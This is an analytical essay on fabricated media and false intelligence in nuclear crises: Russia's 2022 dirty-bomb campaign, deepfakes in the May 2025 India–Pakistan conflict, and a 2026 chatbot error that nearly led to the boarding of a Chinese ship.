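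On Monday the head of Russia's general staff, Valery Gerasimov, called the American and British military chiefs. General Igor Kirillov, who commanded Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defence troops, said that two Ukrainian organisations had orders to build the bomb and that the work was in its "final stage". He added that Russian forces were preparing to operate in radioactive contamination. Russia's UN ambassador wrote to the secretary-general that Moscow would treat the use of such a bomb as nuclear terrorism. NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, warned of a possible false-flag attack, which Russia would stage and blame on Ukraine. Ukraine asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, to send inspectors.

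The UN Security Council met behind closed doors on Tuesday at Russia's request, and Britain's representative called the meeting a waste of time. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said he would not mind if people accused Russia of crying wolf (DeCamp, 2022, *Russia raises dirty bomb allegations at UN Security Council*). President Joe Biden said that using a tactical nuclear weapon, one designed for the battlefield, would be an "incredibly serious mistake". Asked whether Russia was planning a false flag, he said he did not know.

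On Wednesday President Vladimir Putin oversaw Russia's annual nuclear exercise, in which crews fired an intercontinental and a submarine-launched missile, and then repeated the accusation. Shoigu phoned the defence ministers of India and China. Putin made the claim again on Thursday but said Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, since there was "no sense in it for us, neither political nor military". On Friday 28 October, Polyanskiy gave the last explicit warning of an imminent attack. The campaign then stopped abruptly, although individual officials later repeated the accusation. Russian troops had left Kherson city by the second week of November.

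### Old photographs and the question of deepfakes

Russia's foreign ministry posted photographs as evidence, and Kirillov showed slides at his briefing. DW's *Fact check* (2022) and Detector Media's *All the photos that supposedly prove Ukraine's creation of a "dirty bomb"* describe where the pictures came from. The Detector Media piece draws on work by the open-source investigators Benjamin Strick and Eliot Higgins. The table lists the main items and what is known about each.

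| What Russia presented | What it was | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bags of uranium and plutonium for the bomb | Smoke detectors at a Slovenian waste store, photographed in 2010 | Reused photograph |
| The control room of a Kharkiv physics institute | A research reactor at Gatchina, near St Petersburg | Reused photograph |
| Ukrainian "research reactors" | The Beloyarsk power station and a nuclear fuel plant in Novosibirsk, both in Russia | Reused photographs |
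| Two organisations finishing a bomb | No evidence offered | Assertion |
| British help with nuclear weapon components | Unnamed sources | Assertion |
| A plan to pass the blast off as a faulty Russian nuclear warhead | No evidence offered | Assertion |

Kirillov's slides also included a scene from a pro-government Syrian feature film and a picture of panic in New York on 11 September 2001. The bags in the photograph carried the Slovenian word "radioaktivno". The Government of Slovenia's *Radioactive waste in Slovenia is stored safely* (2022) explained that smoke detectors contain a radioactive source, but none of the materials Russia had listed under the photograph.

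None of this was AI-made, although Drollette's introduction to the March 2026 issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* describes the campaign as involving deepfakes. Drollette was summarising an article in that issue by Polina Sinovets, who heads the Odesa Center for Nonproliferation in Ukraine. The magazine's newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes the same article without using the word, and the fact-checkers found only real pictures with false labels. Drollette probably used "deepfakes" loosely, to mean fakery in general. Russia's official case did not rest on an AI-made image, though somebody may have shared one on social media that week.

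AI could have made the pictures harder to expose. DW's checkers ran a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, and the first result for the "Kharkiv" control room was the same photograph on the website of Russia's atomic energy corporation. A newly generated picture would have had no earlier copy, so checkers would have had to look for flaws in the image, compare it with known views of the building, or wait for someone to go there. Better pictures would probably have made less difference to Western governments, which had their own intelligence. The Washington Times (2022) reported that a senior American military official said on 24 October that the United States watched for such a bomb "very closely on a daily basis".

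### How close was a war between NATO and Russia?

Sinovets argues that the world came very close to a second Cuban missile crisis. Russian forces were near collapse and Putin's rule was in danger, so he began to talk of using a tactical nuclear weapon and needed a justification, which a Ukrainian dirty bomb would have supplied. In Drollette's summary, Putin aimed to frighten Ukraine and its allies out of destroying the 20,000 to 30,000 troops withdrawing from Kherson. The danger of a wider war came from how NATO might have responded to a nuclear strike. Stoltenberg had promised "severe consequences" for nuclear use and Austin a "very significant response". A Russian strike would have forced Washington either to carry out those threats against a nuclear power or to abandon them.

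American officials did take the danger of nuclear use seriously. They had intercepted conversations about it within the Russian military, and William Burns, then director of the CIA, later spoke of a "genuine risk" that autumn. The essay *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that American intelligence put the chance at 50%, an estimate tied to the fate of the Russian army at Kherson.

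Other analysts thought Moscow was bluffing and had the bluff under control. The Institute for the Study of War judged that Russia's nuclear threats that October were meant to slow Western military aid, according to Euromaidan Press' *ISW*. CEPA's *Dirty bomb what's Russia's game* likewise says the Kremlin invents threats in order to cut off arms supplies. Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, told PBS's *Ukraine warns Russia may be plotting dirty bomb attack* that the purpose was to create "fear and uncertainty", and that to some extent it had worked. The way the campaign ran supports the view that it was a controlled bluff. Officials started together, repeated the same claims, and stopped together, which suggests central direction. Putin publicly played down the use of nuclear weapons on the fifth day.

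MacKenzie disagrees. He lists five possible explanations: preparation for nuclear use, coercion, sincere belief in the plot, an attempt to rally the Russian public, and distraction. He considers coercion one of the weaker ones, because Russia attached no clear demand to the story and American officials saw no unusual movement of Russian nuclear forces. The lack of a demand is a good objection, since a government can't give in to a threat without knowing what is demanded. But the lack of movement is at least as strong an objection to preparation for nuclear use, which MacKenzie ranks among the stronger explanations. Sincere belief is hard to reconcile with the smoke detectors and with the months in which Russian media had tried out versions of the same story. It remains possible, because leaders can believe a report while their subordinates invent pictures to support it.

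Sinovets and the analysts who saw a bluff agree that Putin wanted to frighten people but differ over what he would have done if that had failed. The timing is inconclusive. A campaign to protect the withdrawal should have lasted until the troops were safe, but it ended more than a week earlier, perhaps because Moscow thought the message had got through. Since the army escaped, Putin never had to choose between losing it and using a nuclear weapon. The most plausible reading is that nuclear use was improbable during those six days but would have become much more likely if Ukraine had surrounded the troops.

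Even a controlled bluff can lead to unintended escalation. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, responded to Russia's first claim by saying that Russians often accuse others of what they plan themselves, and Axios' *"Dirty bomb" fears prompt urgent U.S.-Russia calls* (2022) reports that Washington had made the same observation. By that logic, each time Russia warned of a Ukrainian attack, it gave the West another reason to expect a Russian one. An accidental release of radiation from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, close to the front line, would have given each side apparent proof within hours that the other had attacked.

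### What limited the danger

The most important protection in October 2022 was time. A president warned of incoming missiles has only minutes to respond, but no missiles were in the air then, and Russia could not have used a tactical weapon at once. According to a BusinessLIVE (2022) analysis published a week before the accusation, Putin would probably consult his security council, and the general staff would then have to order troops to mount a warhead on a missile or other delivery vehicle. Western intelligence might detect those steps. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at the Middlebury Institute, expected Putin to let them be seen, in the hope of getting what he wanted without firing.

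Western governments rejected the claim within hours, Slovenia identified its photograph in about two days, and the IAEA reported from the sites on the twelfth day. A leader with 15 minutes to decide would have had only existing intelligence and the record of earlier inspections.

Open channels also helped, although Russia used them to spread the accusation. Shoigu and Austin had gone months without speaking before 21 October and had talked only three times since the invasion in February, according to RFE/RL. The American and Russian military chiefs had last spoken in May. The October calls let Western officials reject the claim directly and warn Russia privately as well as in public. Without them, Western officials would have had to judge the accusation from news reports while Russia fired missiles in a nuclear exercise, and Moscow would have had to judge their reaction in the same way. Russia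 could make a false claim in a call as easily as a true one, so the calls were useful mainly because Western governments had other ways to check what Shoigu told them.

They also gave Russia little to misread. MacKenzie notes that Washington responded almost entirely with statements and private diplomacy, avoiding the bomber patrols and alerts it had used to show resolve in earlier crises. If Russian leaders sincerely feared a plot, an American nuclear alert would have looked like part of it. The private contacts continued after the campaign ended. In November, Burns gave Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, a message from Biden about the consequences of nuclear use, according to Re: Russia.

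The IAEA provided evidence independent of Russia and Ukraine. On 24 October its director general, Rafael Grossi, said that its inspectors regularly visited both sites and had found nothing undeclared at one of them a month earlier (IAEA, *Safeguards Inspectors to Visit Two Nuclear Locations in Ukraine*, 2022). The inspectors returned within days and also visited a third site, a machine-building plant in Dnipro. On 3 November the IAEA (2022) reported that they had been given unfettered access, had taken environmental samples for laboratory analysis, and had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials.

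By then Russia's campaign had been over for nearly a week, so the new inspections cannot have ended it. The prospect of them may have helped end it, because Moscow knew from the second day that inspectors were likely to contradict its claims. Without the IAEA, governments outside the dispute would have had only the competing claims of Russia and of Ukraine and its allies. India was one such government. Its defence minister told Shoigu on 26 October that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons, which took no position on who was telling the truth. American officials later said that pressure from India and China had helped deter Putin.

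IAEA inspections could not prove that Ukraine had no dirty bomb. IAEA safeguards track uranium and plutonium, but a dirty bomb could use a radioactive source from a hospital or factory, and the inspectors visited only three sites in Ukraine. They could refute Russia's specific accusation because it named places to inspect. They also needed an invitation, which Ukraine gave at once. The IAEA could not use inspections to refute a forged report that a nuclear-armed state was fuelling missiles or moving warheads, because such states keep their weapons sites closed to it.

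Early exposure made the claim less useful as a pretext. Goldenberg and Potter had catalogued the story in March, and in October three governments rejected it on the day Shoigu raised it. If a radioactive blast had followed in southern Ukraine, the public would already have heard that Russia might stage one. Without that warning, Russia's version would have been the only one circulating in the first hours. Physical evidence would eventually have contradicted it, since a nuclear explosion is easy to tell from a dirty bomb, but leaders might have had to respond before the measurements came in.

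If Russian leaders believed their own story, they may have seen a flat public rejection as a cover-up. Russia's ambassador in Washington complained that the Western response was "far from serious". Repeated accusations also make exposure less useful as a warning, because each story that comes to nothing makes it easier to dismiss one that Russia does intend as a pretext. Arms Control Today's *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a Russian intelligence service accused Britain and France of considering a transfer of nuclear weapons to Ukraine, and that officials in all three countries quickly denied it.

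## The May 2025 India–Pakistan conflict

For four days in May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones while AI-made fakes of their leaders circulated online. The conflict is better evidence of how synthetic media affects a nuclear crisis than Russia's dirty-bomb campaign, which relied on mislabelled photographs. The fakes fooled several newsrooms, but nobody has shown that they fooled a government.

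### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called the attack a false flag. Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) is the most detailed chronology of what followed. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) adds interviews with 30 experts and former officials from the two countries.

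Shortly after 1 a.m. on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it called terrorist camps. Pakistan said it had shot down six Indian jets, and Clary finds evidence for up to four. Over the next two nights Pakistan apparently sent waves of drones into India, and India attacked Pakistani air defence radars. On the evening of 9 May the US vice president, JD Vance, rang India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a "dramatic escalation". That night India struck at least eleven military sites, including the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad, and Pakistan fired ballistic missiles with conventional warheads. Fewer than 200 people had died by the afternoon of 10 May, when the two armies agreed a ceasefire over their hotline.

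### The spokesman's false admission

On 8 May a deepfake video appeared in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, Pakistan's chief military spokesman, seemed to express regret for the loss of two JF-17 fighters. Someone had added an AI-generated voice to footage of a press conference he gave in December 2024 and altered his mouth movements to match.

Indian accounts spread the clip on X, and it also circulated on WhatsApp. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* names four Indian outlets that reported the admission as fact: the television channel News18 Bangla, the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal. All four later deleted or rewrote their reports.

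Correction took about a day. An X account that follows military news said on 8 May that the video seemed altered, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. At 1:15 p.m. on 9 May, the Indian fact-checking site BOOM published a full analysis by Chatterjee, *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*. Hany Farid, a forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told her that the voice was synthetic and out of sync with the lips. A reverse image search made the checkers' work easier by leading them to the December original, which showed the same journalists in the same seats.

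No official is known to have acted on the video, and both governments were well placed to recognize it as fake. Pakistan's army knew what its spokesman had said, and India's air force had its own records of what it had fired at. The fake general said Pakistan wanted peace and asked India to choose dialogue, so an Indian officer who believed him would have had less reason to strike again. But a forger could just as easily have made him threaten retaliation.

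### Invented battles

The fabricated battle footage included AI-generated video, old film and plain invention. One AI-made video supposedly showed a crashed Indian Rafale jet. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani site, traced it to an Instagram account that had posted it on 3 May, four days before the first strike, with a label saying it involved AI. Such a label does little for people who see a copy on another platform. Another deepfake showed Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, conceding defeat. The Quint, an Indian news site, found that its makers had used real clips from 7 May.

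Other fakes were made without AI. Users shared a 2020 picture of an Israeli airstrike in Rafah as an attack by an Indian aircraft carrier, according to a fact-checker's post shown in Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025). Some people passed off a plane crash in Philadelphia as an attack on the port of Karachi, according to The Juggernaut's *This Conflict's Disinformation is Out of Control*, while Indian channels claimed that whole Pakistani cities had been "wiped off the map". Two channels reported that a Pakistani pilot had been captured, which India's defence ministry denied.

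There is no single measure of how far the misinformation spread. One deepfake, in which Donald Trump accused India of breaking the ceasefire, had more than 344,000 views on Facebook when Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) exposed it on 27 May, long after the fighting. WhoWhatWhy reports that Indian fact-checkers documented more than 70 major cases in the first 48 hours. One of them, Uzair Rizvi, says in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* that a month's worth of misinformation arrived within a few hours. This supports Herbert Lin's argument that false leads can overwhelm the people who check them, but the evidence comes from journalists, and nobody has published a similar count for intelligence analysts.

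A reported phone call about Karachi is the closest thing to evidence that false reports of battles influenced an official's behaviour. An Indian journalist close to the Modi government reported that Pakistan's head of military operations called the Indian side at 10:38 a.m. on 10 May, worried about an imminent attack on Karachi's port. Social media had carried false reports of an attack there. But the Indian navy was at sea in the region, which would be enough to explain his worry. Clary also notes that the call is missing from the official timeline and may not have happened as described.

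### Radiation at Kirana Hills

Kirana Hills, about eight kilometres from Pakistan's Sargodha airbase, is believed to hold nuclear weapons. On 11 May, Indian Air Marshal A. K. Bharti listed Sargodha among the targets, and Indian news channels then speculated that India had hit the hills too. Bharti denied it the next day: "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there."

The rumour continued after the denial. On 13 May several X users, some with verified accounts, shared a memo in which a Pakistani ministry supposedly confirmed a radiation leak. Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* points out that the memo misspelt "confidential", gave the time of the leak as "24-55 hours" and attributed the leak to indium-192, a radioactive source that nobody sells. The right-wing site OpIndia ran a story on the memo but admitted it might be fake. At least one video of the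 supposed strike dated from 2015.

BOOM called the memo a forgery the same evening (Alphonso, 2025, *Fake Letter Claims Radiation Leak In Pakistan*), and Pakistan's climate ministry disowned it on 14 May. On 15 May the IAEA said that, based on the information it had, no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked (The Week, 2025, *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan*). This independent answer came two days after the memo appeared. The officials who responded to the rumour only denied it.

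The memo came three days after the ceasefire, so it cannot have influenced the fighting. It might have done more harm if it had appeared earlier. Pakistan would soon have known whether its own depot was leaking, but its commanders might have taken excited Indian broadcasts about a strike on a nuclear store as a sign of what India meant to do next.

### Conflicting reports from Pakistan's nuclear command

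The reports about the National Command Authority, the civilian and military body that oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, came from Pakistani officials themselves. At about 7:30 a.m. on 10 May, Reuters quoted the military as saying that Sharif had called a meeting of the authority. Many outlets around the world carried the story, including The Daily Star in *Pakistan PM calls meeting of body that oversees nuclear arsenal*. By 10:30 a.m. the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, had told a television channel that no meeting had taken place or was planned, according to Malay Mail's *Pakistan's defence minister rejects claims of nuclear discussions after military operation* (2025). In 2016 Asif had replied to the invented AWD News story with a nuclear threat.

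For three hours, foreign governments had good reason to think that Pakistan's leaders were about to discuss nuclear weapons. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke that morning to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and seems to have secured Pakistan's agreement to seek a ceasefire during that call or soon afterwards. Clary thinks the announcement may have prompted the call. The US government published its summary of the call at about 8 a.m. Pakistani time, so American officials would have had less than half an hour to react to the announcement.

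Washington was alarmed before the announcement. Vance had called Modi more than ten hours earlier. McClafferty, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that US intelligence on 9 May suggested India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile at Pakistan, which made the Trump administration fear nuclear escalation. Clary suggests that Pakistani leaders dropped the meeting to give the ceasefire talks more time. The military may equally have announced it to frighten Washington into intervening, or officials may have contradicted each other in the confusion. Whatever the reason, a forged announcement or denial would have been very hard to spot that morning.

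### The recording of a nuclear alert

*The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) makes the most alarming claim about the conflict, which is also the weakest. It claims that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media in the hours after the strikes of 10 May. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence institution, published the article with a note that the views are the writers' own.

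Their link for the passage leads to a July 2025 opinion piece in Modern Diplomacy, *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*, by Adan Mirza, a doctoral student in Islamabad. Mirza makes the same claim in one sentence, without naming the commander, linking to a recording or citing anyone who examined one. The later article therefore adds no independent evidence.

Other accounts do not support the claim. McClafferty describes deepfakes of Indian officials apologising and Pakistani leaders conceding defeat, but no nuclear alert, nor does Clary's chronology include one. The fact-checks of Chaudhry's video, Sharif's video and the radiation memo concern other forgeries. A voice message could have passed through private WhatsApp groups without leaving a public trace, so the recording may have existed. Until someone produces it or a fact-check from the time, there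 is too little evidence to count it as an event of the conflict. Nazir and Imtiaz are also unreliable on crisis hotlines. They write that the two countries have none "worthy of the name", although they agreed the ceasefire on one.

### How long a missile takes

If a false report of an attack reached commanders in South Asia, they would have very little time to check it. Published flight times vary because they assume different missiles and distances. *Early Warning in South Asia* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2003) calculated that a ballistic missile could arrive in as little as five minutes. According to Scientific American, that could be a missile fired on a low path from a Pakistani airbase to New Delhi. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* gives estimates for cruise missiles, which fly under power like pilotless aircraft.

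| Missile | Flight time | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile, Pakistan to New Delhi | From 5 minutes | Low trajectory |
| BrahMos cruise missile, India to Pakistan | 2 to 5 minutes | 2.8 to 3.5 times the speed of sound, from northern or central India |
| Pakistani subsonic cruise missile to India | 10 to 15 minutes | 0.8 times the speed of sound |

At those speeds, a BrahMos missile covers roughly 100 to 360 kilometres in two to five minutes. Those flight times fit a launcher and a target fairly close to the border, but much of central India is farther away. CISS, a Pakistani think tank, puts the flight time between the two countries at less than three minutes, which is possible only over short distances.

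India has imported an Israeli radar that could detect a ballistic missile and work out its course within 110 seconds of launch. If the missile's flight took five minutes, Indian officials would have 190 seconds left to decide whether the warning was real, tell the prime minister and respond. American officers needed about six to eight minutes to dismiss the false alarm of November 1979, even though they could compare data from satellites and several radars.

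Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana argued from these numbers in *When early warning is no warning* (2004) that early warning has no significant use in South Asia and makes accidental nuclear war more likely. They proposed that India and Pakistan agree not to install it. A warning that nobody has time to check can still provoke a launch. The drawback of their proposal is that sensors are also the best means of exposing a forgery. A government without them has less evidence for judging whether a video of a missile launch is real.

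Their argument is persuasive as long as neither side plans to launch on warning. India has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and usually stores its warheads apart from its missiles, so its leaders could wait for an explosion before deciding anything. Pakistan keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first, but mainly to stop a conventional defeat, which would take hours or days to develop. That may be why flight times mattered less than the figures suggest in May 2025, when most of the decisions to strike came hours apart.

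### Weapons and bases with two uses

A commander who correctly detects a missile may still not know what it carries. *Missile developments in Southern Asia* (Sethi, 2021) lists this "payload ambiguity" among the region's main missile developments. India and Pakistan both have missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and cruise missiles are harder to track than ballistic ones. In the May 2025 conflict, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan for the first time, and Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India for the first time. A forged report that one of these missiles carried a nuclear warhead would have been about a real missile already in flight.

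Strikes on bases can also be misread. Nur Khan is just over a mile from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that the strike there was not aimed at nuclear facilities. She points out that Pakistan could still have read it as a threat to destroy its nuclear command, and considers this the most serious risk of inadvertent escalation in the conflict. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters that the attack "left us with no option but to retaliate" (report carried by BusinessWorld). A fake order or a fake intercepted call suggesting that India would strike the nuclear headquarters next would have been consistent with what Pakistani officers could see for themselves.

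### Pressure from television and the public

Leaders who know that a story is false may still face a public that believes it. Several of McClafferty's interviewees said that local elections in India gave politicians a strong reason to act tough. One said that if leaders use warlike language, "your constituency will demand some action that matches the rhetoric". Much of the warlike language came from television. Khan (2025), in *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*, summarises a study by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, which found that both mainstream newsrooms and social media platforms had spread the propaganda.

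Government censorship made some of the corrections harder to access. OONI's *Information Controls in India and Pakistan During the May 2025 Conflict* found, from tests of internet connections between 1 April and 29 May, that some Indian networks blocked 12 news sites. One was The Express Tribune, which had exposed the deepfake of Chaudhry. Indians who saw the fake may not have been able to open the Pakistani article correcting it, although Indian fact-checkers published their own corrections.

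The clearest case of false information creating pressure to escalate came from Pakistan's military, which denied sending the first wave of drones on the night of 7 May. When India responded by striking air defences, including in Lahore, Pakistanis who believed the denial saw the strikes as a new, unprovoked attack. Clary reports that some members of the Pakistani elite complained in private that their government should already have hit back, although it apparently had and could not say so.

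### Did false media change any decisions?

Based on public evidence, deepfakes and fabricated footage affected what people believed much more than what governments did. The main military decisions followed real events: a massacre, airstrikes, drones and missiles. Most known fakes also concerned things that at least one of the governments could check immediately, such as whether its own general had made a statement.

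This evidence is weaker than it sounds because McClafferty interviewed experts and former officials, not the people giving orders, and neither government has published its records. Her interviewees said the volume of contradictory reports made it hard to tell which sources were reliable. She calls false information a "potential" accelerant, and the evidence supports little more than that. An officer who acted on a fake would also have strong reason not to disclose it.

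Statements by officials are more likely to have influenced the crisis. The announcement about the nuclear command may have hastened American diplomacy, and the denial of the drone attacks probably increased the pressure on Pakistan to retaliate. A third case is harder to interpret. At about 1:45 a.m. on 10 May, Chaudhry himself announced that India had fired six missiles into its own state of Punjab. There is no evidence that this happened. Clary suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attack, which began at about that time, or may have misread signs of the coming Indian strikes. If Pakistan did misread those signs, a false belief about Indian missiles could have influenced its decision to attack.

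False beliefs may also have helped end the fighting. Pakistan seems to have agreed to seek a ceasefire before it could have learned how little damage its missiles had done, and both governments told their publics that they had won. That made stopping easier, although McClafferty finds no evidence that it was decisive. The harm may come later, because a public that remembers a victory will expect another one. Pervaiz (2026), in *One Year After Pahalgam*, likewise suggests that the rival stories of May 2025 could shape the next crisis.

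### Few channels and a proposed deepfake hotline

India and Pakistan have few ways to check information with each other. The most useful in May 2025 was the hotline between their directors-general of military operations. In some earlier crises it had gone unused because each side feared that the other would lie, and a hoax call in 2008 had shown that other channels could also be used to deceive. In 2025 both armies kept using the hotline, but not always promptly. Pakistan's director-general called at 9:15 a.m. Indian time on 10 May, but his counterpart, who India said was in a meeting, did not speak to him until four hours later.

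The other arrangements are modest, and none was written to deal with forged media. Under a 1988 agreement, the two states promise not to attack each other's declared nuclear facilities, and some of McClafferty's interviewees credited it with keeping those sites safe in 2025. Mian and Ramana (2008) complained that almost ten years of nuclear talks had otherwise produced only notice of missile tests and a hotline for nuclear accidents.

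Mirza proposes a joint procedure for India and Pakistan to handle suspected deepfakes. The two governments would report them through a hotline, check them together and agree on technical standards for AI-generated content. They might share a version of Vastav AI, an Indian detection tool. Academics and technologists from both countries would meet unofficially to work out how to label fakes and warn the public. Mirza would add these measures to the existing military hotline and foreign ministry contacts, perhaps with support from a body both states belong to, such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

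The simplest part of the plan is the most promising. If a clip shows a Pakistani general, Pakistan's army can say within minutes whether he spoke those words and send the original footage. Indian and Pakistani fact-checking sites separately concluded that the Chaudhry video was fake, which shows that the two sides can agree on such questions. A shared detection tool is a worse idea because either government could use it to test forgeries until one passed.

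The procedure would work less well for reports of military action. Pakistan denied drone attacks that almost certainly took place, so India would have little reason to believe a Pakistani officer who called a video of missile launchers a fake. For those claims, each side needs evidence that the other does not control, such as its own radar or satellite pictures, or confirmation from a third country. The United States acted as that third country in May 2025, but only after Vance had publicly called the war "fundamentally none of our business". Even for the simpler forgeries, both armies would have to promise to answer the phone quickly, because a four-hour wait is far longer than any missile flight between the two countries.

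## The false AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. It was an error rather than an attack, since the analyst relied on a chatbot's wrong answer and no public evidence suggests that an adversary planted it. Aircraft took off because of the report before anyone found the mistake, whereas nobody has shown that the deepfakes of May 2025 changed a military decision.

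### What CNN reported

A false AI-assisted report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme spread through the US military. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces. The analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public material with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

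All of this rests on anonymous sources. Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military had made plans to intercept the ship. A long extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) shows that fewer of them supported the details. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said that military planes were in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

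CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, also gave no immediate comment. Two weeks later, Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) said the incident still had not been independently verified.

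The interception plans are credible, since four people described them. "Almost started a war" is one person's opinion. For a war to start, the crew would have had to resist or China to retaliate, and both governments would then have had to keep escalating. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, which would have taken many more steps. A safer claim is that the United States came close to using force against another nuclear power's ship because of a false report. Even that complicates Peter W. Singer's use of the Iran war as a reassuring example, because he was writing about the decision to go to war, and AI can also distort the smaller decisions that follow.

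### Where nobody checked

CNN's sources described no check on the finding until just before the operation. Earlier checks may have taken place and missed the error, but a careful reader could have caught it at several points.

The error began when the chatbot misidentified the cargo. A specialist in nuclear equipment could have checked the identification against the manifest, but nobody is known to have done so before the analyst turned the chatbot's answer into a report. The chatbot had also mixed public material with intercepts. Unless it listed the source for each claim, the analyst would have struggled to see how weak the evidence for the central claim was.

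Rewriting the finding as a standard report hid AI's role in producing it, which would have been a useful warning. Officials learned of that role only when they investigated further. Shanahan had warned in 2025 that leaders might not know that AI played any part in the information they see, and this seems to have happened to the people planning a military operation. The report then spread through the military, and no one has said that a second analyst repeated the work. Aircraft took off before anyone went back to the underlying intelligence.

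A closer look at the report stopped the operation shortly before it was due to begin. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that CNN did not explain how officials discovered the error. They may have been following a standing rule to re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, in which case a safeguard worked, though late, or one officer may have happened to be suspicious, in which case the good outcome was luck. Either way, they had time to check because a cargo ship does not get far in a few hours.

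A hostile government could exploit the same gaps. The public material the chatbot used is the easiest to tamper with because outsiders can publish it, while the classified intercepts would be much harder to alter. Adversaries already study public shipping data. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes an Iran-linked user of the AI model Claude who gathered American naval positions from public information. That user was collecting information, not planting it, and the ship incident does not prove that an outsider could get a falsehood into an intelligence report.

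A deliberately planted false report would probably be harder to catch than this accidental error was. Checking the original documents tends to expose an accidental error because they don't support it, but a forger can supply documents that support the false claim. With forged documents, the last-minute check that stopped the boarding in 2026 might have seemed to confirm the report.

### Why people believed the report

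Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That is likely but unproven, because nobody has said what else the analyst consulted or whether anything contradicted the chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. "With AI, it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment," she said. People in the field already knew of this danger. *The Dangers of Overreliance* (Clark, 2025), a commentary by a former special operations intelligence officer, described it a year before CNN's story.

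People were in charge at every step, from asking the question to circulating the answer and planning the boarding. Petrov was also checking a machine's output in 1983, but he knew it came from a new satellite system, which he distrusted. The officers who read the ship report had no such reason to doubt it.

The report may also have made one judgement look like several. A single chatbot had identified the cargo, but a claim that draws on both public sources and intercepts seems to have two kinds of evidence behind it. Suppose the odds of finding nuclear components on such a ship are 1 to 200, and one good source raises them tenfold. The probability is then about 5%. A reader who thinks two independent sources agree will multiply by ten twice and get 33%.

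The report's format also mattered. Schuler writes that the familiar layout apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers have good reasons to trust that layout, because it normally means an analyst has weighed the sources and someone has reviewed the result, but AI can copy it without either having happened.

The war left less time for such work. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that on the war's first day, 28 February, an American strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school was one of 1,000 targets that American forces struck that day, and Keating writes that outdated data was the likely cause. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found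 two main failures: someone had missed a note from an intelligence analyst, and the military's systems did not share information. The analyst's warning therefore never reached the people choosing targets. The software company Palantir has since changed its Maven targeting system to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a strike.

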